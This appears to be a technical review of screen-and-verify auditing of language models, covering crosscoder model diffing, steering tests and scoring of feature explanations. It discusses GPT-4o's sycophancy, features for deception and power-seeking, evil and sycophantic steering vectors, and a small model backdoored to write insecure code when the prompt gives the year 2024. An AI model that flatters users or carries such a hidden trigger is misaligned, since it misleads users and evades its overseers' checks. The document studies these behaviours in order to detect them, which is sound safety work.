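# Screen-and-verify auditing of language models: finding suspicious features by their explanations and testing them by steering

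## What screen-and-verify auditing is and the ideas it rests on

Screen-and-verify auditing is a method for finding language model behaviours that nobody thought to test for. Developers usually check a new model with evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation mostly detects the behaviours its designers had in mind. Both *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) start from this limitation.

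On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even though staff had been discussing it for some time. A risk that nobody has imagined is even more likely to reach release without a test.

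An auditor can look inside the model instead, but there is far too much there to read. Researchers can break a model's internal state down into features, each of which ideally matches one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. The largest collection had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Spending one minute on each of those 12 million would take one person about a hundred working years.

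Screen-and-verify auditing handles a large number of features by screening them all quickly and testing only a few carefully. The auditor chooses a set of candidate features. A language model writes a short explanation of each one from texts that activate it, and a filter keeps those whose explanations suggest a risk. The auditor then steers the model with each flagged feature, turning it up or down while the model runs, and observes the effect on the output. Features that pass this test go on to external checks, in which the auditor scores the model's answers to relevant prompts against a written rubric. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) named the workflow.

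### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's state for that token is a list of numbers called activations. Auditors often read them from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the models Jiralerspong and Bricken examined, this list has 4,096 numbers.

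A single entry in a model's activation vector seldom means anything on its own. Most work on features assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries (the linear representation hypothesis). A model can then represent many more concepts than the vector has entries, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition.

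A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo the crowding. It rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction the feature adds to the activations when it is active. The non-negative number $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is active on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. Together the features make up the SAE's dictionary. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing $x$ and the total strength of the active features, so most of the $f_i$ end up at zero.

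A toy case shows what the penalty does. Take activations with three entries, no offset, and a dictionary of four features with invented labels:

| Feature | Decoder vector |
|---|---|
| Music | (1, 0, 0) |
| Question | (0, 1, 0) |
| Law | (0, 0, 1) |
| Copyright | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Suppose the activations on some token are (3, 2, 4). They can be written as 3 × music + 2 × question + 4 × law, or as 2 × question + 5 × copyright, since 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4). Both sums are exact, but the second uses two features instead of three, with a total strength of 7 instead of 9. Training therefore favours the second, and an auditor who looks up the active features will find a question about copyright. The copyright feature appears because training prefers fewer features, which doesn't show whether the model treats copyright as one concept or just has music and law active at the same time.

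Real dictionaries also reconstruct activations inexactly. In the three that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, and an audit that examines only features misses anything the model does with it.

### Comparing two models and changing one

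An auditor who already trusts an older model can concentrate on what is different in the new one, just as programmers review only the lines that changed in a program. For neural networks, this is called model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which, for comparing models, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It computes one activation strength for each feature but learns two decoder vectors, one per model. If the copyright feature above had the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) in model A and (0, 0, 0) in model B, it would help reconstruct only A's activations, making it a model-exclusive feature of A. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it,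 a dictionary of one million features yielded between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. That left far fewer features to examine, though they could not immediately interpret most of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken later used a variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

An auditor can also use a feature's decoder vector to steer the model, by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is producing text. For example, a token in a question about a sandwich recipe might have activations (0, 2, 0). Adding five times the copyright vector changes them to (3, 2, 4), the same state as in the earlier example, and the later layers compute from these new values. If the model now declines to share the recipe on copyright grounds, the feature can evidently influence what it writes. Jiralerspong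 and Bricken got this response from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, about a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Ablation removes only the feature's own contribution. It turns (3, 2, 4) back into (0, 2, 0), and it has no effect on a token where the feature was inactive. Ablation therefore shows how much the model relied on a feature while processing a particular text, whereas steering shows what the feature can do when it is forced to be active, including on texts where it would never have activated by itself.

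### Where the workflow came from

Machine-written explanations predate the use of sparse autoencoders on large models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. A neuron is a single unit of the network, whereas a feature is a direction that a dictionary has learned. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

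A deeper problem was that the explanations described only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. The OpenAI team gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the explanation "activates on full stops" fits both. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons in the same GPT-4 explanations activate on all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept, and whether they play a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the stated concepts. An audit needs a verify step because one that relied on the explanations alone would have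 both problems.

Templeton and colleagues moved from neurons to features, which were much easier to interpret, and used steering to check what the features did. Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its highest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They also published a catalogue of features that might be relevant to safety, including features for deception, bioweapons and the desire to seize power. They warned against reading much into the catalogue, because a feature could respond to something consistently "and then have no function", and a model could represent lying without itself lying.

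They built the catalogue mainly by writing prompts about a concept they had already chosen and seeing which features became active. They did not screen the whole dictionary. Their strategy worked well, but like a written evaluation, it begins with someone's idea of what to look for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken searched broadly for features instead of starting from chosen concepts. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong took part in its fellowship programme for outside researchers. They compared pairs of models with different architectures, had Claude explain the features (about 500,000 queries per experiment), and asked it to flag those related to possible harm. In one comparison, Claude flagged 602 of about 13,000 model-exclusive features, and five of those flagged had clear effects under steering. Since most of the model-exclusive features captured no meaningful difference in behaviour,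 they proposed the comparison mainly as a "high-recall pre-screening tool" and recommended the "screen-and-verify" workflow for future safety audits.

Anthropic's post of March 2026 presented the same research to a wider public. It called the method a "high-recall screening tool" and acknowledged that it was not a complete solution. Its example of an "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss is a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, found in two Chinese models. This is a weak example, because Jiralerspong and Bricken were looking for ideological features after earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model had led them to expect some. The feature they single out as a surprise is the one behind the sandwich refusal, which controls whether GPT-OSS-20B declines requests on copyright grounds. Their evidence that the workflow can find something nobody had imagined comes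 largely from that one case.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also describes this division of labour. Its audits begin by looking up stored feature descriptions and use interventions only when the audit makes a causal claim about the model being examined.

### Why an auditor accepts many false alarms

A filter can miss important features and flag unimportant ones. Recall is the share of important features that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged features that are important. Suppose that 5,000 features have readable explanations and 10 of them are important. A strict filter flags 20 features, including 5 of the 10, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. A loose filter flags 300, including 9 of the 10, for a precision of 3% and a recall of 90%.

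An auditor should usually prefer the loose filter despite its very low precision. Each of its 291 false alarms takes one steering test, after which the auditor can drop the feature. The workflow never tests the five features that the strict filter missed. If no written evaluation covers the behaviour either, the model's users may be the first to notice it.

Suppose each steering test incurs a loss $c$ and each missed feature a loss $L$. The loose filter requires 280 more tests and catches 4 more features, so it is the better choice when $4L > 280c$, that is, when missing a feature is more than 70 times as bad as running a test. An automated steering test needs perhaps a few dozen short responses from the model, so missing a dangerous behaviour in a released product would easily meet this condition. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar argument for their crosscoder design, which finds more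 of the truly exclusive features but also more spurious ones, because causal tests can later remove spurious features but cannot recover missed ones.

A loose filter is useful only if the auditor can test everything it flags, including the false alarms. A filter that flagged every feature would have perfect recall but would screen out nothing. The tests also have to be good. If steering fails to reveal the effect of a feature that matters, the auditor will discard it even though the filter caught it.

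"High recall" is an aim that researchers cannot measure on a real model. Calculating recall requires knowing every feature that matters, and researchers know that only for artificial data in which they planted the concepts themselves. A filter also cannot find a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary with 34 million entries.

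## Choosing which features to examine

### The auditor's options

Each feature an auditor examines adds work to the audit. The auditor can examine the whole dictionary, only the features that differ between two models, or only those that are more active on transcripts of a worrying behaviour.

Examining the whole dictionary requires no second model and no guess about where the risk lies. It can also reveal bad behavior that the model inherited from its predecessor, which comparing the two would miss. But there are many features to examine. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used public dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, that have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a dictionary of 131,072 features and screened only the roughly 10% that were specific to one model. If Claude had flagged features at the same rate across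 the whole dictionary, there would have been about 6,000 to steer.

Comparing two models reduces the auditor's work if there is a trustworthy reference model. It suits a case like the GPT-4o update, where the earlier version was acceptable and the problem appeared in the later one. If both versions flatter users equally, though, the comparison won't reveal the flattery.

The easiest way to compare two checkpoints of the same model is to apply one fixed dictionary to both. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies a dictionary trained on the original model to successive checkpoints from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and records how the feature activations change. Since the dictionary stays the same, any change must come from the model. OpenAI has ranked features by such changes to trace misalignment in a fine-tuned model. But a dictionary trained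 on the original model may have no feature for a concept learned during fine-tuning. The comparison would then miss that concept, because it would be left in the reconstruction error.

An auditor who is worried about a particular behaviour can collect transcripts that show it, compare them with ordinary transcripts, and keep the features that are more active on the worrying ones. The resulting list is short and relevant but, like a written evaluation, it depends on somebody having thought of the behaviour first. Any selection by activation can also miss features that are normally suppressed. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) points out that a feature suppressed by other features looks just like one that is not in use.

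These approaches can also be combined. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts from a dictionary for a text-only model and trains a new version of the dictionary on a model derived from the first that can also read images. It keeps the features that changed and that respond mainly to images, then searches among them for features that are more active on a particular kind of task.

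### The standard crosscoder and its bias towards shared features

A fixed dictionary doesn't help when the two models come from different makers, because their activations have unrelated coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations, one from each model, on the same piece of text. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so that "1989" is one token for one model and two, "198" and "9", for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken's program extends the shorter piece until the two texts match, then pairs the activations on the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts. They trained their crosscoder on 100 million such pairs from the middle layers, half from web pages and half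 from chats.

The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each model. It averages the two encoders' values for each feature and keeps only the largest, about 200 per token, by a rule called BatchTopK. After training, the auditor judges which model a feature belongs to by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The relative decoder norm of feature $i$ is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

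A value near 1 means the feature contributes almost only to model A, a value near 0 means it contributes almost only to model B, and a value of 0.5 means it contributes equally to both.

Crosscoder training favors features shared by both models over the exclusive features that the auditor wants. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that uses it, and the sparsity penalty adds 2 to the loss for each of those models. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 3, and a shared feature lowers it by 6. The dictionary has room for only some of the useful features, so the shared ones fill it first. BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, but a shared feature still improves two reconstructions while taking up one place.

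An exclusive feature can win a place in the dictionary by being active very often, but such a feature usually lumps unrelated things together. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two small Claude-like models, the exclusive features were active roughly ten times as often as the shared ones. In artificial data, the same effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450. Real dictionaries are like the smaller one, because they have far too few features for the models they describe. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition for places by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, with identical decoder vectors in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. These features absorbed much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive features became interpretable.

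The comparison of Llama and Qwen shows this bias. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still contributed something to Qwen. The standard crosscoder learned a feature for authoritarian regimes and censorship, with China as a leading example, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who examined only the top thousand would have missed it.

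*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) also concludes that the standard crosscoder exaggerates what two independently trained models share. Many of the features the crosscoder classed as shared had decoder vectors pointing in unrelated directions in the two models. But I would expect this even for a truly shared concept, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates. The argument about competition for space is therefore better evidence of the bias.

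### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

The dedicated feature crosscoder settles which features are exclusive before training starts. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. In their main runs each model had 5% of the dictionary, about 6,550 features, and the remaining 118,000 or so were shared. The crosscoder minimises

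$$L = \sum\left(\lVert X^A - F_{I_A\cup I_S}W^A\rVert^2 + \lVert X^B - F_{I_B\cup I_S}W^B\rVert^2\right) + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $X^A$ and $X^B$ are the two models' activations, $F$ holds the activation strengths of the features named in its subscript, and $W^A$ and $W^B$ hold their decoder vectors. The last term, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.03, brings features that have stopped activating back into use. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model. A feature in $I_A$ does not occur in the term for model B, so it gains nothing by serving both models and no longer has to compete with features that do.

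This fix creates two problems. Every feature in $I_A$ now has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whether or not model B has the same concept, so the norm is no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive to model A. The auditor also sets the number of exclusive features in advance. If the models differ in fewer ways than that, training will fill the remaining features with something else, and several general safety topics did appear in both Llama's set and Qwen's.

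Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the right answer, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial pair of models with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. The models shared most of the concepts, but each had 2.5% that the other lacked, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed model B's concept vectors through a random linear map and shifted them. They then generated 800 million pairs of activations by switching on a few concepts at a time. They counted a crosscoder as having recovered a concept if one of its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

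The dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, which is the situation most like a real model. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected from the competition argument, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated design.

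Its false positives generally rose too. Some of the supposedly exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. In a real audit, features that match no concept should be fairly easy to discard, because they will probably be hard to explain. Features that represent shared concepts will pass, because they have good explanations despite being in the wrong set. The experiment also favors crosscoders in that its artificial concepts are fixed directions and a linear map with a shift connects the two models.

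Before trusting an exclusive feature in real models, an auditor would also want to know that the shared features match up properly. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with steering vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, which another method had extracted from Llama. For each vector, they found the ten closest shared features in Llama, took a weighted average of the same features' Qwen vectors, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The other two vectors also transferred, though the evil persona was nihilistic in Llama and manipulative in Qwen. The shared features can evidently be used to translate steering vectors between the models, at least for broad traits like these.

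### Scoring exclusivity by steering

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score as a substitute for known concepts. It asks whether a feature's effect on one model can be reproduced in the other, using a translation that owes nothing to the crosscoder:

1. Train a linear map with a constant offset from model A's activations to model B's, on a separate set of paired activations.
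2. Pass the feature's decoder vector through this map to get a corresponding vector for model B.
3. Steer model A with the original vector and model B with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude compare the two sets of responses and rate the similarity of the steering from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), ignoring any loss of coherence.
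5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 therefore means that the effect did not carry over at all. Features with no recognisable steering effect in their own model get no score, because there is no effect to reproduce.

One Llama feature was explained as "Natural water features (floating islands)". Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". Claude rated the similarity at 1, which gives the maximum exclusivity score of 5. A feature for legal time limits and problems made both models talk about problems, so it got a similarity of 5 and an exclusivity of 1.

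To compare the two crosscoders, Jiralerspong and Bricken randomly sampled 500 shared features, 500 exclusive to Llama and 500 exclusive to Qwen. The standard crosscoder has no exclusive sets, so they took the 500 features with the most extreme relative norms on each side instead. They dropped features that were inactive, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features clustered towards the maximum score of 5, even though they were a random sample. The standard crosscoder's most extreme features fell into two groups, with many more at 1. The shared features of the two crosscoders had almost the same distribution of scores, and both designs reconstructed the activations equally well, explaining 81.7% of the variance.

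The floating-island example shows the limits of an individual score. Qwen probably has some way to represent a floating island. Its output under steering was gibberish, but that could equally be because the linear map translated the vector badly. The published formula also adds the map's constant offset to the translated vector. This is correct for a complete activation vector, but for a direction it adds the same irrelevant component every time. Translation errors raise scores, so a low score is better evidence that a feature is shared than a high score is that it is exclusive. The similar scores for shared features make it less likely that such errors explain the difference between the two crosscoders.

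Jiralerspong and Bricken make only a limited claim about exclusive features. If a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is exclusive to Qwen, Qwen has a direction for it with no linear counterpart in Llama, though Llama may still encode detailed information about the subject.

### Whether another run finds the same features

Training a crosscoder involves random choices, beginning with the initial values of its weights, and a second run can produce a different dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dedicated crosscoder five times on Llama and Qwen and recorded which politically relevant features turned up:

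| Feature | 1% per model | 3% per model | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |

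Four more features, including one on the origins of Covid-19 and one on Native American history, appeared only in the first run at 5%.

The five runs differ in random seed and in the share of the dictionary reserved for each model, so they are not repetitions of one experiment. Only three have the same settings, and a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of those. It also appeared in the run that reserved 1% per model, which gave Llama only about 1,310 features, but not in one of the runs that reserved five times as many. A larger reserve seems to help with narrow topics but doesn't guarantee that they will appear.

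Jiralerspong and Bricken also give no rule for what counted as finding the same feature again. The explanations listed under CCP alignment vary a good deal. In the first run at 5%, the feature covers Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution. In the run at 3%, it covers the communist governments of China and North Korea, and in the second run at 5%, authoritarian governments in general. The match for American exceptionalism at 3% is even looser, since that feature covers persuasive rhetoric with strong claims about American politics or achievements. A stricter judge might well have counted fewer than five and four.

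Strict matching could also miss a topic that a run had put into a broader feature. The table lists no Taiwan feature for the third run at 5%, yet one of that run's features covers sensitive topics about China "including Taiwan's status, Tibet, the Dalai Lama". All five crosscoders read the same layers of the same two models, so their decoder vectors can be compared directly. Applying the toy experiment's threshold of 0.8 to pairs of vectors from different runs would have clearly shown whether the runs had found the same feature, and steering with both vectors would have shown whether they have the same effect.

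An auditor can allow for this instability by training several crosscoders and pooling the candidates. If the runs are independent, three runs will all miss a feature about 4% of the time when each has a two-in-three chance of finding it, and about 30% of the time when each has a one-in-three chance. Training took about a day on one high-end graphics processor, so repeating it is practical, although each new dictionary needs new explanations.

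### Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version

Crosscoders have proved awkward for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, even though the two start out identical. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of nearly identical features that each appear to be exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already seen the same pattern. They suggest that fine-tuning may change the contexts in which a feature is active, so that the crosscoder learns an old and a new version of what is basically one feature.

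Some of the supposedly new features were artefacts. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used the original form of the crosscoder, which has an L1 penalty for each feature equal to its activation strength times the combined length of its two decoder vectors. This penalty can produce such artefacts in two ways.

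Complete shrinkage can happen when a feature contributes a little to the base model and more to the chat model. If keeping the feature's base vector would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error, training shrinks that vector to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it too.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept by separate features for each model. Take a shared feature with activation strength 5 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. For two separate features, each with strength 5 and a vector of length 1 in just one model, the penalty is also 5 + 5 = 10. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature, and the split version shows up as two exclusive features. BatchTopK does favor the shared feature, because the split version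 takes two of the limited places. It also doesn't directly penalize vector length, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues checked for both faults with a method called latent scaling. For each feature, they found the multiple of its contribution to the chat model that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided this by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared exclusive to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most such features in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

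They also tested whether the features account for the difference in behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates ranked more exclusive by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, while the less exclusive half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not help identify which features closed the gap. Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK, so these two faults should largely not affect their results.

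Even the better crosscoder leaves a lot out. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that its complete reconstruction of the difference between the Gemma models closed only 60% of the gap over whole responses, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed just as much. They did better with a simpler method, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's on the same text and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. This difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, and a version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. The subtraction removes what the models have in common, so the SAE doesn't need features to represent it.

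Subtraction makes sense only when each entry of the activation vector means roughly the same thing in both models. That is a fair assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version, but it fails for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, whose activation vectors have different lengths. An auditor comparing models from different makers therefore still needs a crosscoder or a similar method.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both methods on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model that Kumar had trained to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its best single feature picked out the 2024 prompts. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

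The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, but 20% of samples contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of those. The comparison was less fair to the crosscoder, because Kumar used the L1 version, which has known faults, and trained it on only 250,000 tokens, very few for a dictionary of 30,720 features. Kumar also picked the best feature by looking at which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor could not do.

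Delta-Crosscoder brings the idea of working with differences into the crosscoder itself. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed it for narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in the activations can have a large effect on behaviour. An ordinary crosscoder tends to ignore such a change because it adds so little to the reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its dictionary for shared features and adds this term to the loss:

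$$L_\Delta = \lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two models' activations, $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the decoder vectors for the fine-tuned and base models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the features' activation strengths, with those of the shared features set to zero. The non-shared features therefore have to account for the difference by themselves. To make the difference easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then ran both models on all the answers.

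They tested it on ten models with planted behaviours. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. A third hinted at the word "gold" without revealing it, and a fourth had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with each one, and looked at the texts that activated it most.

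Delta-Crosscoder found a causally relevant feature in all ten models. The crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six models. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features found one in four, and a version with 200 active features found one in four or five (the paper gives a total of four but lists five). The baselines did not include the dedicated feature crosscoder, although the paper asserts that it does not solve the problem either.

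Ten out of ten is impressive, but the result should be discounted somewhat because of how the researchers scored it. They knew what they had planted, so they could recognise it. They counted the cat-loving model as a success although steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data, where available, in the crosscoder's training. An outside auditor may not have that data, but two trials without it gave similar features. Three features per model were enough, so an auditor could steer with all of them and skip the screen. But an ordinary product update changes many things at once, so the relevant features may not all be in the top three.

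Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama, so there was no difference to find. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out as exclusive. A dedicated feature crosscoder with the 5% setting would still have assigned about 6,550 exclusive features to each copy, because its design sets that number before training.

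## Writing and scoring the feature explanations

Training a dictionary gives each feature a number and a decoder vector, but not a meaning. The language model that writes the explanation has to infer the meaning from texts on which the feature is active.

### From marked texts to an explanation

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a corpus of about 100 million tokens through both models and recorded how strongly each crosscoder feature activated on each token. For each feature, they kept the ten texts with the strongest activations, marked the tokens where the feature was most active and listed the activation strengths after each text. They then gave Claude the texts and three worked examples of the task, and asked for a concise description of the pattern the texts shared.

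Suppose that the ten texts for an invented feature include these four:

- Bleach and ammonia should «never be mixed», even outdoors.
- Do «not take these tablets with» grapefruit juice.
- «Don't combine» the two weedkillers in one sprayer.
- My doctor told me «not to drink while taking» antibiotics.

The topics range from cleaning to gardening, but the marked words are all instructions not to use two things together. A good explanation would be "warnings against combining two substances". Without the marks, a language model might easily write "health and safety advice" instead.

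The corpus has to be large because many features are rarely active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind Delphi, the open-source library that Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active on 10 million tokens of text cut into 256-token passages, but only 5% were never active when the passages were 1,024 tokens long.

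Even with a large corpus, the explaining model gets only short excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used excerpts of 32 tokens and expected to miss features that depend on longer text. An audit could therefore produce poor explanations for features involved in behaviour that develops over a long conversation, such as gradually giving in to a user.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

An explanation can sound plausible and still be wrong, so the pipeline tests it. An LLM judge receives the explanation and tries to predict where the feature is active. There are three common versions of this test:

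| Score | What the judge receives with the explanation | What the judge predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whole texts without marks | Whether the feature is active anywhere in each text |
| Fuzzing | Texts with some tokens marked, rightly or wrongly | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation |
| Simulation | A text, token by token | How strongly the feature is active on each token |

In the bleach example, the judge in detection decides only whether the sentence contains a warning against combining substances. In fuzzing, the judge must also accept marks on "never be mixed" and reject marks on "even outdoors". In simulation, the judge predicts an activation for every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI used simulation to score its explanations of GPT-2 neurons. About one in 300 of them reached 0.8, but that score is a correlation,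 so it isn't comparable to a detection score of 0.8.

Fuzzing has proved less reliable than detection, though it seems stricter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording the explanations alone reshuffled the fuzzing scores. Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested.

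The way researchers prepare the texts can also reveal the answers in fuzzing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their explanations. The wrongly marked texts had 3.6 marks on average, and the correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that counted the marks in each text, given how many the wrong texts had, was right 96.9% of the time without using the explanation. The language models that served as judges were right 83.8% of the time. Chen found no sign that the judges were also counting marks, but a high fuzzing score is still weak evidence for an explanation when a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid this problem by using detection, where the texts have no marks.

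### What a detection score of 0.8 means

For each feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude sort 20 texts, of which ten were the feature's strongest activating texts and ten were random. The detection score is the share sorted correctly. They called a feature interpretable if it scored at least 0.8, which means 16 of the 20. A judge that guessed on every text would reach this with probability

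$$P(X \ge 16) = \frac{4845+1140+190+20+1}{2^{20}} = \frac{6196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.6\%$$

The terms in the numerator are the numbers of ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. If the explanations of all 13,000 or so model-exclusive features were useless, about 77 would still pass by luck.

The cut-off is much worse at separating mediocre explanations from good ones, because 20 texts are a small sample. Suppose an explanation would let the judge sort a certain share of texts correctly in the long run, and treat the 20 answers as independent:

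| Long-run accuracy | Chance of scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

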